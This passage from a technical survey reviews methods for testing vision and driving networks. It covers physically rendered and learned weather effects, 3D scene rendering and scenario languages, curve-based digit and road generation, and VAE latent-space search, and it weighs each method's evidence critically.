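This makes β a convenient search parameter. A tester can try a coarse grid of values, bisect where the result changes, and report that a network starts to miss a pedestrian when visibility drops below, say, 80 metres. The seed's labels still apply because nothing in the scene has moved. In very thick fog, however, they become an unfair oracle. At β = 0.06, only 0.25% of the light from an object 100 metres away reaches the camera. A black lorry and a white one at that distance would differ by less than one grey level out of 255, so missing either should not count against the network.

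The formula requires a depth map, which gives the distance to the scene at every pixel. The photographs came from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes recorded with a pair of cameras, and the distances estimated from the two views contained errors and large holes. To repair them, Sakaridis and colleagues divided each photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a flat surface to every patch with enough good measurements. They gave each remaining patch the surface of a nearby patch with a similar colour. Mistakes in the depth map can produce false failures. At β = 0.03, 64% of the light from a pedestrian 15 metres away should reach the camera, but if the map wrongly places her at the distance of a wall 40 metres away, the simulated fog lets through only 30%.

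The model also assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and that the light is the same throughout it, which generally holds only by day. Sunny photographs make poor seeds because their sharp shadows remain visible through the fog. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only overcast scenes in which their program had correctly picked out the sky, which left 550 of 3,475 finely labelled photographs.

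They tested a network that labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. Trained in clear weather, it lost accuracy rapidly as β rose. Copies retrained at one fog density performed well up to that density and worse beyond it. Retraining on 498 synthetic images also raised the network's score on 101 real foggy photographs from 34.9% to 37.8%. This modest gain suggests that the synthetic fog has some useful features in common with real fog. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, got better results on real fog around Zurich by training on 25,000 entirely computer-generated scenes, and the best results by combining the two kinds of data.

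### Rendered rain and snow

Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* that in rain of 50 millimetres an hour, only about 1% of drops are close enough to the camera to fill a pixel. Their program draws the rest as a veil, using the fog model with a transmission of exp(−0.312·R^0.67·d). R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour, and d is the distance from the camera, which must be in kilometres for the constants to make sense. At 200 millimetres an hour, the veil is about as thick as fog with a visibility of 280 metres.

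The program then simulates the larger drops one by one, accounting for the car's speed, which slants the streaks. For each drop it picks a streak of the right size from a database and bends it to fit the drop's path. A drop gathers light from a much wider angle than the camera does, so the program also has to estimate the lighting outside the frame.

By varying the rainfall rate R, Tremblay and colleagues could compare networks in conditions from light rain to a violent storm. ESPNet, one of six networks that label pixels, ranked among the top three in clear weather, but at 200 millimetres of rain an hour it lost 85% of its score and came last.

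Snow rendering also relies on distance. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (2022) gives each flake a 3D position and hides it when an object is closer to the camera. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) uses gravity and wind to move 6,000 flakes between video frames. *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds haze to clear images with the fog model, then overlays real snowfall recorded with a special camera.

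Falling drops and flakes are only part of how bad weather changes an image, and sometimes other effects matter more. In the real rainy photographs that Tremblay and colleagues took from nuScenes, a driving dataset, no falling rain was visible, but the scenes were dark and overcast, with blurred drops on the lens. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) imitates such drops by giving each one a position, size and speed that carry over from frame to frame, so it slides across the picture instead of flickering. Wet ground is harder to simulate. *AutoWeather4D* can place puddles on a road in correct perspective, but ordinary driving video doesn't show the shallow dips where water would really collect.

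### Night

Darkening a daytime photograph leaves the street lamps off and the sun's shadows in place. In *Sun Off, Lights On*, Tzevelekakis, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rebuild the scene in three dimensions from a single photograph. Their program estimates the shapes and materials, looks for 16 kinds of objects that might emit light after dark, and switches them on at random, with rules that make a car's two headlights behave alike. It then traces rays of light through the scene. The resulting images were more useful than those of competing methods, including diffusion models, for adapting a network to real night photographs. Tzevelekakis and colleagues attribute this to the other methods working on a flat image, without modelling how lamplight falls on objects.

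Even ray tracing leaves things out. *NPSim* (2025), a similar method, does not reproduce the motion blur that long exposures cause at night.

### DeepRoad and learned translation

Image translation avoids the physics by learning what bad weather looks like from examples. *DeepRoad* applied it to driving networks in 2018, partly in response to the fog and rain filters in *DeepTest*. According to *DeepRoad*, those filters dimmed the picture and mixed in a smoky texture for fog, and drew lines over it for rain, so a failure might be the fault of the test image. This is a serious objection, since the two filters produced most of the errors that *DeepTest* reported. *DeepRoad* works in four steps:

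1. The researchers collect two sets of images: sunny frames from Udacity's driving videos, and 1,000 frames of heavy snow or hard rain from YouTube. The sets show different roads, so no image needs a counterpart in the other set.
2. They train a translation network called UNIT, which has an encoder and a generator for each kind of weather. The encoders turn images into vectors in one shared latent space, and the generators turn vectors back into images. Ideally, a sunny road and the same road in snow get the same vector. Training rewards translations that a second network can't tell from real images, and also requires that an image translated to snow and back match the original.
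3. The sunny encoder turns a new road scene x into a vector, and the snow generator turns that vector into a snowy version, τ(x).
4. The steering network N processes both images. The tool records an inconsistency if |N(τ(x)) − N(x)| exceeds a chosen limit.

The table gives the number of inconsistencies for three networks from Udacity's competition.

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
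|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

These networks are long out of date, but Autumn's results are still instructive. In rain, all of its inconsistencies exceeded 40 degrees, which looks more like a complete breakdown than a series of steering mistakes. *DeepRoad* suggests that Autumn did badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. But Autumn first computes the motion between frames, and *DeepRoad* translates each frame separately, so flicker between the translated frames may have contributed.

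The evidence that the images were realistic is weak. The researchers judged them by eye, and UNIT learned each kind of weather from a single video, so it may also have learned features specific to that video's camera. Kang and colleagues also point out that the method needs a new dataset for every condition.

Translation produces convincing pictures. Tremblay and colleagues asked 67 people to rate the realism of rain in images. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs averaged 0.77, translated images 0.68 and physically rendered images 0.44. Unlike the rendered scenes, the translated ones looked wet. But the translation network put the reflection of a pole in the middle of a street that had no pole, and it blurred whole images, probably because its rainy training photographs had drops on the lens.

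The translation also gave no control over the amount of rain. A tester therefore can't bisect between "sunny" and "rainy" to find where the network starts to fail, and learns only that it fails in whatever rain the translation adds. Tremblay and colleagues restored this control by translating the image first and then rendering streaks over it at a chosen rainfall, though people rated the result lower, at 0.52.

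### Editing with diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. A pretrained model can already generate deserts and dust storms, so the tester does not have to collect pictures of them. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) places such models between a driving simulator and the network under test. The network receives the edited image, while the simulator still moves the car according to its own physics. A failure therefore means that the car leaves its lane or hits something, rather than that the steering angle changes on a single frame.

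They compared three ways of controlling the edit. In instruction-editing, the model receives the image and a command such as "change season to autumn", and two settings determine how closely it follows each. If the text has too much weight, the road changes too. Inpainting protects the road with a mask supplied by the simulator and repaints everything else. The third method, inpainting with refinement, adds noise to the inpainted image and then removes the noise so that the road and surroundings match. A map of the edges in the original image guides this last step, but the road can still shift.

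To catch edits that alter the road, a separate network marks the road pixels in the original and the edited image. The program scores their overlap from 0 to 1 and discards any edit that scores below 0.9. It discarded about 48% of the instruction-edited images, 12% of the refined ones and under 1% of the inpainted ones. Baresi and colleagues then asked people whether pairs of images showed the same road. Among the 87 pairs on which people agreed, the program accepted 51 edits, and people rejected 3 of those, or 6%. The paper reports this error as 3% because it divides by all 87 pairs. The program also discarded 16 edits that people considered fine.

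Diffusion models took one to two seconds per image, too slow for a running simulation, and consecutive frames could differ drastically. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a faster translation network to imitate each kind of edit, which cut the time per image to 12 milliseconds.

Four lane-keeping networks drove in nine conditions, each produced by all three methods. They failed 600 times, compared with 31 times in the simulator's own range of weather and daylight. These totals come from different sets of runs, so their ratio is not a ratio of failure rates. Instruction-editing, which people had rated the least realistic method, accounted for 411 of the 600 failures, and inpainting with refinement, rated the most realistic, accounted for 92. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may mislead the networks. Still, some failures occurred on stretches of track where the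 networks had not failed in the simulator's own conditions, and retraining on the edited images reduced failures in those conditions by 35% on average.

In a second simulator, CARLA, the city-driving system InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles in the edited scenes but did neither in the originals. Here the overlap check covered traffic lights as well as roads. But marking which pixels belong to a traffic light doesn't establish which lamp is lit, and the fast translation network redraws the whole image, so it could change the light's color. Someone would have to check the images InterFuser received in those 25 cases before counting them all as driving errors.

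Baresi and colleagues left out snow and rain because a slippery road may require different steering. The same objection applies to *DeepRoad*, which required a network to steer the same way in heavy snow as in sunshine.

### Comparison with real bad weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, measured how well results on synthetic corruptions predict results in real weather. They took networks trained to label the pixels of clear Cityscapes images and tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They then calculated the correlation between the networks' scores on the two sets.

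| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are, on average, a reliable substitute for real ones. That may be too strong, because a better network tends to do better on any set of images, which alone would produce some correlation between synthetic and real results. A high correlation also means only that the networks rank similarly on both, so a network could still lose far more accuracy in real snow than in synthetic snow.

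The weak result for night is unsurprising, since changing an image's brightness does not add lit lamps. The weak result for fog is harder to explain. ImageNet-C's frost predicted the results in real fog much better than its fog did, although both are applied without regard to distance, so this alone does not seem to explain fog's low correlation. The synthetic snow had the highest correlation of all, even though it looked unlike real snow to people. A tester who chose between these corruptions by eye could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

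## Scene models and drawn shapes with named parameters

Editing a photograph of the front of a bus cannot show its back. For that view the tester needs a renderer, which computes a picture from a description of a scene. The description specifies the shape, surface and position of each object, as well as the lights, background and camera. The tester knows the correct label because they put the bus in the scene. Many renderers can also output the exact outline of the bus and its distance from the camera, which would take people a long time to mark on a photograph.

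If φ stands for all the settings in the description, R(φ) for the rendered image and y for the correct label, the tester looks for settings at which

f(R(φ)) ≠ y.

There are still too many combinations of settings to try them all. Ten parameters with 20 values each give 20¹⁰ ≈ 10¹³ scenes. A computer that rendered and classified a thousand scenes a second would need more than 300 years.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

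In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) varied only an object's pose, which takes three numbers for position and three for rotation. Yaw turns a bus left or right, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side. The researchers bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, which were 20 vehicles and 10 street objects such as traffic lights. They used a plain background so that the network could not use the surroundings to identify the object.

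They first checked that the network could recognise rendered objects. On ordinary views, Inception-v3, a Google classifier from 2015, classified 83% of the renderings correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs. They then sampled random poses under three kinds of lighting. For the median object, the network classified only 3.09% of the poses correctly. The network's wrong answers included 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

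The 3.09% figure depends heavily on the poses the search allows. The angles were uniformly random, so most of the vehicles were tilted or upside down. Only the object's centre had to lie inside the frame, and the object could be far enough away to look small. People would also find some of these pictures hard, and many of the others would rarely occur on a road, so the experiment does not estimate how often the network would fail in use. But it does show that good accuracy on ordinary views is weak evidence of accuracy on other views.

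Small changes in pose could also cause errors. Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest change that caused an error was typically a rotation of 8 to 10 degrees, a sideways shift of two pixels or a 5.4% change in apparent size. A hundred random angles around a full circle are 3.6 degrees apart on average, so this search could easily have missed smaller rotations that cause errors.

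Random search works well when almost every pose causes an error. It is harder to produce one particular wrong answer, and a gradient can help with that. Ordinary renderers do not supply derivatives, so Alcorn and colleagues estimated them by rendering the scene twice for each parameter w:

∂L/∂w ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h

Here L is a score that falls as the network gives the target class a higher probability, and h is a tiny step. This search typically reached the target class in 92% of trials, compared with 78% for random search. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests of flat rotations and shifts, a gradient search did worse than ten random guesses. Gradient search may have done better for Alcorn and colleagues because they started each search from the most promising of 300 random poses.

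They also tested whether other networks failed on the same poses. Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with at least 90% confidence, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% and ResNet-50 99.4%. This is limited evidence of a shared fault, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. The networks also mostly gave different wrong labels. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, and AlexNet in 10.1%. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of photographs, misclassified 75.5% of the poses.

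Training AlexNet on rendered poses cut its error on the same 30 objects to 6.7%. On seven objects outside the training set, the error was still 89.2%, so the network had mostly learned the particular 3D models it was trained on. These networks are all old, and the figures do not show how current ones would perform.

### Tracing failures to parts of the scene

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tool for investigating what causes a network's failures, which a developer cannot learn from a high failure rate alone. The tester supplies 3D objects and backgrounds, chooses which properties to vary, and picks a search rule such as a grid. The tool renders the scenes in Blender, a free 3D graphics program, then runs the network on them and stores each prediction with the scene's settings. The tester can then see how accuracy changes with one setting, or with two together.

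Leclerc and colleagues tested ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 69.8%, on renderings of a coffee mug in front of 408 backgrounds. The network was most accurate with skies, fields and mountains and least accurate with indoor and city scenes, although mugs are much more common indoors. Accuracy was generally lower for backgrounds with more edges, so clutter is a more likely cause of the errors than an unfamiliar setting.

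Some failures appeared only when two settings combined. For example, the network usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size, but not in one well-lit mountain scene.

The network also recognised the mug less often when its inside was visible. Mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so Leclerc and colleagues suspected that the network relied on the drink. They added a setting that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered the same views with different mixtures. The prediction stayed the same for every mixture in only 20.7% of the views. Coffee made the network more likely to predict "coffee mug", water made it more likely to predict "bucket", and milk made it more likely to predict "cup" or "pill bottle".

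Only the liquid changed within a view, so it must have caused the change in the prediction. This would be hard to establish from photographs, which differ in many ways at once. However, not every changed prediction was an error, because a mug of milk is also a cup. The mug was also a poor test object because the network recognised only 13.4% of its renderings, even on a plain white background, compared with 42% of ImageNet's photographs of mugs.

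The tool can also create objects that users are unlikely to photograph. When Leclerc and colleagues covered teapots, hammers and other objects in animal skin, accuracy fell by 90–95% on views that the network had previously classified correctly. The network's answers then usually matched the skin better than the shape, which shows that it relied more on texture.

### Describing and searching traffic scenes

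Street scenes need more than a range for each setting, because the position of one car limits where the others can be. If a program placed twelve cars at random, some would overlap and others would face sideways. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, developed a programming language for describing realistic random scenes. Once the program has loaded a simulator's map, two lines are enough to describe a simple scene:

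```
ego = Car
Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))
```

The first line puts the car with the camera at a random point on the road, facing in the direction of traffic. The second puts another car 20 to 40 metres ahead and up to 10 metres to either side. Each run of the program produces a different scene.

The tester can also add requirements, for example that the second car must be visible. The program generates a scene, discards it if it breaks a requirement, and tries again. To save time, it first rules out positions that can't work, such as those where part of a car would extend past the edge of the road. In the experiments, finding a valid scene took at most several hundred attempts, or a few seconds.

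Fremont and colleagues used these programs to test a car detector on scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They compared sunny scenes at noon with rainy ones at midnight. The detector's precision, the share of its reported cars that were correct, fell from 85.7% to 72.8%. Its recall, the share of the real cars that it found, fell only slightly, from 94.3% to 92.8%. Rain and darkness therefore mainly caused false or badly placed detections, not missed cars.

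A program can also generate scenes similar to a known failure. In one scene the detector reported three cars where there was only one, a precision of 33.3%. Fremont and colleagues varied some features of this scene and kept the others fixed. Precision was 80.3% when they varied the car's model and colour, and 50.5% when they varied the background. This suggests that the car's model and colour contributed more to the failure than the background did. However, precision was only 61.3% when they varied the model, colour and background together, so the effects do not add up.

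Finding rare violations takes a search as well as a description. VerifAI, the toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues presented in *VERIFAI* (2019), runs simulations and checks them against a requirement. The tester writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. One example is that a car must always stay more than 5 metres from another. The toolkit then scores how safely each simulated drive met the requirement:

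ρ = min over all times t of (distance at time t − 5)

A drive in which the cars came no closer than 8 metres has ρ = 3. If their closest distance was 4 metres, ρ = −1 and the drive violates the requirement. A search can therefore use ρ as its fitness function, with lower values closer to a failure. Some of the toolkit's search methods do not use earlier scores, while others use them to concentrate on settings that gave low values. A guided search can find violations faster, but unlike random sampling, it does not give an estimate of the failure rate.

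Dreossi and colleagues tested a simulated car that had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car changed lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The search varied the positions and angles of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. The network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Tests on single images could have revealed the missed cones, but not the resulting crash.

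Scenic is still in use. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares language models of different sizes on generating driving scenarios as Scenic programs for the CARLA driving simulator. If language models can do this reliably, testers will be able to describe scenes in ordinary English, but will still have to check that the program matches the description.

### Digits and roads made from curves

A digit classifier can be tested without a 3D scene, because a few curves are enough to describe a handwritten digit. DeepJanus, the tool that Riccio and Tonella built to find failure boundaries, first converts an MNIST image into Bézier curves. A curve of this kind runs from a start point P₀ to an end point P₃, and two control points, P₁ and P₂, determine how it bends:

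B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²t·P₁ + 3(1 − t)t²·P₂ + t³P₃, for t from 0 to 1.

DeepJanus moves one of these points slightly and turns the curves back into an image. Moving P₁ by one pixel shifts the curve by at most 4/9 of a pixel and keeps it smooth. The new digit therefore looks like slightly different handwriting.

For driving tests, DeepJanus sets the course of a road with ten control points. It draws a smooth line through them, rejects any road that crosses itself, and sends the rest to a driving simulator, where the network under test steers a car along the whole road.

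The search looks for pairs of similar inputs, m₁ and m₂, of which the network handles only one correctly. Each pair starts as two copies of the same seed, with a small change to one copy. DeepJanus gives every input a margin e, which is negative if the network fails. For a digit, e is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For a road, it is half the width of the lane minus the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane. The search has two fitness functions:

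f₁ = (distance to the nearest stored pair) − k · (distance between m₁ and m₂), to be maximised
f₂ = e(m₁) · e(m₂) if this is positive, and −1 otherwise, to be minimised

Suppose the two inputs have margins of 0.6 and 0.2, so f₂ is 0.12. If a mutation lowers the smaller margin to −0.1, the product becomes negative and f₂ drops to −1, because the failure boundary lies between the two inputs. If both inputs fail, the product is positive again, so moving further into the failure region does not improve f₂. Maximising f₁ keeps the two inputs in each pair similar and keeps the pairs apart from one another, and the constant k sets the balance between these aims.

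Riccio and Tonella tested two digit classifiers with accuracies of 99.11% and 84.34%. For each classifier, they took 90 misclassified digits from the pairs found and asked people to read them. People correctly read 82 of the digits that the weaker classifier got wrong and 69 of those that the better one got wrong, and they were less confident about the second group. The better classifier therefore failed mostly on harder digits, but many of its failures were still real errors. Only one person read each digit, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

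Pixel distance separated the two classifiers much less clearly. The 5s that the better classifier misclassified were on average 10.60 away from a standard 5 in a computer font, compared with 10.33 for the weaker one. The difference was statistically significant but less than 3%, and it would be of little use without the pictures.

For roads, a US design guideline replaced human judgement. At the car's speed of 15 miles an hour, it requires every bend to have a radius of at least 47 feet (about 14 metres). A network trained on 30 varied roads failed on 142 of the generated roads, and only one met the guideline, by 11 centimetres. A network trained on a single winding road failed on 229, of which 56 met the guideline. A road designer could build those 56 roads, so they expose a fault in the network.

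### Maps of interpretable features

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) describes digits with the same curves but arranges the results on a map. Unlike a list of failures, the map shows which kinds of digit cause them. Each axis measures a feature that people can understand, such as stroke thickness. Each cell holds the input that came closest to failure, or failed most clearly, for its combination of features.

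To choose the axes, three of the researchers looked at handwritten digits, named the features that distinguished them and rated 630 images. They then looked for measurements that matched their ratings:

| Feature | Measurement | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke thickness | Number of pixels with a value above 127 | 0.67 |
| Gaps in the digit | Total distance between its separate pieces | 0.90 |
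| Rotation | Slope of a straight line fitted to the non-black pixels | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 0.05 |

They dropped smoothness, which they had also found hard to agree on. The correlation for rotation is fairly weak, so a digit's position on that axis is only a rough guide to how tilted it looks.

The search fills the map as follows:

1. It picks a filled cell at random and copies the digit in it.
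2. It changes the curves slightly and draws the new digit.
3. It measures the features of the new digit to find the cell where it belongs.
4. It runs the classifier and stores the digit if the cell is empty or if the new digit has a lower margin than the one already there.

Suppose a cell for thin, upright digits contains a 5 with a margin of 0.3. A new thin, upright 5 with a margin of 0.1 replaces it. A thick, upright 5 with a margin of 0.8 is far from failure, and an ordinary search for low margins would discard it. This search keeps it if the cell for thick, upright digits is empty, and changes to it can then lead to thick digits that the network gets wrong.

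In an hour, DeepHyperion found an average of 7,292 misclassified 5s when the map's axes were rotation and thickness. DeepJanus found 43, but it discards most pairs that resemble those it has already stored, so the totals are hard to compare. The number of cells containing at least one failure is a more useful measure. For every pair of digit features, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells, more than either of the tools it was compared with. This is unsurprising, since DeepHyperion was designed to fill the map and the other tools were not.

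The map's axes can also describe the car's behaviour, which can distinguish a car that drifts steadily out of its lane from one that swerves. When the axes were the car's average distance from the lane centre and the variation in its steering, DeepHyperion found failures in an average of 53.4 cells, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus.

For each cell, Zohdinasab and colleagues also calculate the share of generated inputs that failed. They consider a combination of features risky if this share is above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 0.65. With a 95% interval, five failures in five attempts are too few, but eight in eight are enough. The search keeps changing digits that are already close to failure, so these shares are not failure rates for ordinary handwriting. Some of the digits may also be unreadable. The tool requires the control points to stay inside the image,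 but this does not guarantee that a very thick 5 still looks like a 5.

### The cost of a model and the gap to real images

Someone has to build each of these models, and Leclerc and colleagues collected 3D objects for only 16 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Curves suit digits because a digit is little more than its strokes, but a photograph of a market has hundreds of objects, materials and reflections to model. A program can rebuild a scene from a photograph, as Tzevelekakis and colleagues did for streets at night, but it must estimate much of what the camera did not record. Scene models also do not always supply the correct answers, and some space simulators do not produce labelled maps.

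Rendered images also differ from camera images, so a network may fail on one and not on the other. Leclerc and colleagues measured how often this happened, using a studio room and a 3D model of it. For each object, they chose five renderings that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it got wrong, then photographed the real object in the same positions. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Unrelated results would have agreed about half the time, so the renderings were a useful guide. They were less reliable for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill, whose reflections are hard to reproduce.

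In a driving test, small differences between the simulator and the real world can also build up as the car moves. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared a simulator with a real self-driving car on a test track in California. The car turned right while a dummy pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. In the simulator, they tried 1,294 variants of this scenario. The car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, measured between their centres, in 2% of them. They then repeated seven variants on the track:

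| Result in the simulator | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 1 (6.7%) |

The simulator was useful for choosing which tests to run on the track, where about 25 runs took eight people a day. But with only eight runs, the true share of unsafe runs could be from about 30% to 86%. Distances also differed widely between the simulator and the track. In one variant, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in the simulator but came within 1.94 metres in one track run.

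Rendering was only one possible cause of these differences. Someone had to start the dummy by hand, and the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight slope accurately. Even simulations with identical settings produced different drives. The car also detected obstacles with a laser scanner, so the experiment measured the gap for a complete driving system rather than for camera images. In the one collision, the system had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

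Newer tests still rely on simulators, as in the robot tasks in *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) and the driving scenes that Baresi and colleagues edited with diffusion models.

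## Variational autoencoders as a search space

People have to build scene models by hand, but a variational autoencoder (VAE) can learn a rough substitute from example images. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced this type of generative model. A search can change a VAE's latent vectors much as it would change a scene's settings, although the latent numbers have no names or allowed ranges.

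### Encoder, decoder and prior

A VAE consists of two networks. The encoder takes an image x and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent number. Together these describe a small cloud of latent vectors centred on μ. The decoder takes a single latent vector z and turns it into an image. During training, the program picks a vector from the image's cloud by computing

z = μ + σε

for each latent number, where ε is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. It then compares the decoder's output with the original image and adjusts both networks.

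The prior is the distribution assumed for the latent vectors when no image is given. In Kingma and Welling's example, each component of the vector is an independent standard normal variable. After training, a tester can generate a new image without a seed by drawing a vector from the prior and decoding it. The tester can also encode a seed, change its vector slightly and decode the result.

Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the training images:

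L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the image's cloud, p(z) is the prior, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the original image when it receives z. The first part is the reconstruction term, an average over vectors from the cloud, which is high when the decoder can restore the image. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the cloud differs from the prior. For normal distributions it is

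KL = ½ Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²), summed over the latent numbers j.

A latent number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the divergence, while one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8.

A search needs both terms. The reconstruction term ensures that a seed survives encoding and decoding, so the search starts from that seed. With this term alone, however, the encoder could shrink every cloud almost to a point and scatter the points far apart. The decoder would then have no training on the vectors between them, and a small step from a seed could produce nonsense. The divergence term penalises both the shrinking and the scattering, which pushes the clouds together until they overlap. Small steps then usually lead to plausible images, and draws from the prior fall where the decoder has had training. Too much weight on this term would make every cloud the same, and the latent vector would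 carry no information about the image.

L(x) is called the evidence lower bound because it is never greater than log p(x), the log of the probability that the model gives to the image x. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the gap between L(x) and log p(x) is the divergence between the encoder's cloud and the true distribution of latent vectors that could have produced x. Maximising the bound therefore tends to improve both the encoder and the generator. But the bound is averaged over the training images, so even a high value does not guarantee a valid image at every vector a search might reach.

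### Distances in the latent space

Kang and colleagues built their test generator, SINVAD, on VAEs. Their MNIST model has 400 latent numbers, which is fewer than the 784 pixels in an image but still far more than the 7 to 13 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for MNIST. The main benefit of searching the latent space is more plausible images, because most changes to the latent vector alter the shape of a digit instead of adding static.

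Interpolation shows the difference. To move from an image x₀ to another image x₁, Kang and colleagues mixed their latent vectors and decoded the mixture:

x_t = D((1 − t)·E(x₀) + t·E(x₁)), for t from 0 to 1,

where E is the encoder and D is the decoder. In their examples, the intermediate images still looked somewhat like digits, whereas mixing the pixels directly gave an unnatural blend of the two pictures.

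A point between two good latent vectors may lie far from the data. The squared length of a standard normal vector with 400 numbers averages 400, so its length is about 20, and nearly all draws have lengths between 18 and 22. Each number in the midpoint of two independent draws has a variance of ½, so the midpoint's squared length averages 200 and its length is about 14. The chance of drawing a vector that short from the prior is less than one in 10^16. If the training images' latent vectors follow the prior, the decoder has had almost no training at this distance from the origin.

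The midpoint could still decode to a good digit. A VAE may use only a few dozen of its 400 latent numbers and ignore the rest, which would make the total length a poor guide to image quality. Stretching the midpoint to a length of 20 would put it at a typical distance from the origin, but not necessarily in a direction where the data lie, so the tester has to look at the decoded images.

### Searching for a chosen level of surprise

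One of SINVAD's searches looks for an image that is unusual, by a chosen amount, for the network under test. It uses surprise adequacy, which measures how much the network's internal activity on an input differs from its activity on the training data. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced the measure. Kim, Feldt and Yoo objected that neuron coverage only counts the neurons above a threshold and gives little information about any single input.

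For an input x, the activation trace α(x) is the list of outputs of a chosen set of neurons, often one layer. The likelihood-based version of the measure estimates how densely the training images' traces are packed around α(x). It places a small bell-shaped curve K on the trace of each of the n training images and averages their heights at α(x):

f̂(x) = (1/n) Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))
LSA(x) = −log f̂(x)

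A density of 0.01 gives a surprise of 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. For a classifier, the comparison uses only the training images that the network puts in the same class as x, because an image may be typical of digits in general but unusual for a 4.

A distance-based version divides the distance from α(x) to the nearest training trace of the same predicted class by the distance from that trace to the nearest trace of any other class. A high value means the input is far from training examples of its predicted class, relative to the spacing between classes.

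Kim, Feldt and Yoo argue that a test set should range from familiar inputs to very surprising ones. They divide surprise values up to a chosen limit into equal intervals and calculate the share of intervals that contain at least one test input. The limit is necessary because an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign given to an animal classifier.

SINVAD uses hill climbing to find an image x whose surprise, LSA(x), is close to a target value s, with |LSA(x) − s| as the fitness function. It starts from a random latent vector and changes one element at a time. It adds a standard normal random number to the element, decodes the new vector, measures the surprise and keeps the change if the surprise is closer to s. If the target is 20 and the current image has a surprise of 26, the search accepts a change that lowers the surprise to 23, but then rejects one that lowers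 it to 15, because 15 is further from 20 than 23 is.

When Kang and colleagues ran the same search on raw pixels, it produced static from a random start and digits covered in noise from real test images. All these images reached the same fitness as the digits from the latent search, so surprise adequacy cannot distinguish valid images from invalid ones. The decoder made the latent search's images plausible, and the fitness function only selected among them.

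### Finding the nearest image of another class

SINVAD's other main search starts from a seed x₀ and looks for a similar image that the network puts in a different class. Its fitness function, which a genetic algorithm minimises, is

f(x) = ∞ if the network gives x the same class as x₀, and |E(x) − E(x₀)| otherwise.

If the seed is a 4, a candidate at a latent distance of 3 that the network still classifies as a 4 has infinite fitness and is useless to the search. A candidate classified as a 9 at a distance of 12 is better, and one classified as a 9 at a distance of 8 is better still.

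The algorithm works as follows:

1. It encodes the seed and makes a population of candidates by adding standard normal noise to its latent vector.
2. It decodes and classifies every candidate and keeps the ten with the lowest fitness.
3. It combines pairs of these by crossover and adds noise to the latent numbers in which the result differs from the seed.
4. It sets some randomly chosen latent numbers back to the seed's values, then returns to step 2 with the ten survivors and their offspring.

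Resetting numbers removes unnecessary changes. If the network still gives the image another class after a reset, the candidate is usually closer to the seed and therefore fitter.

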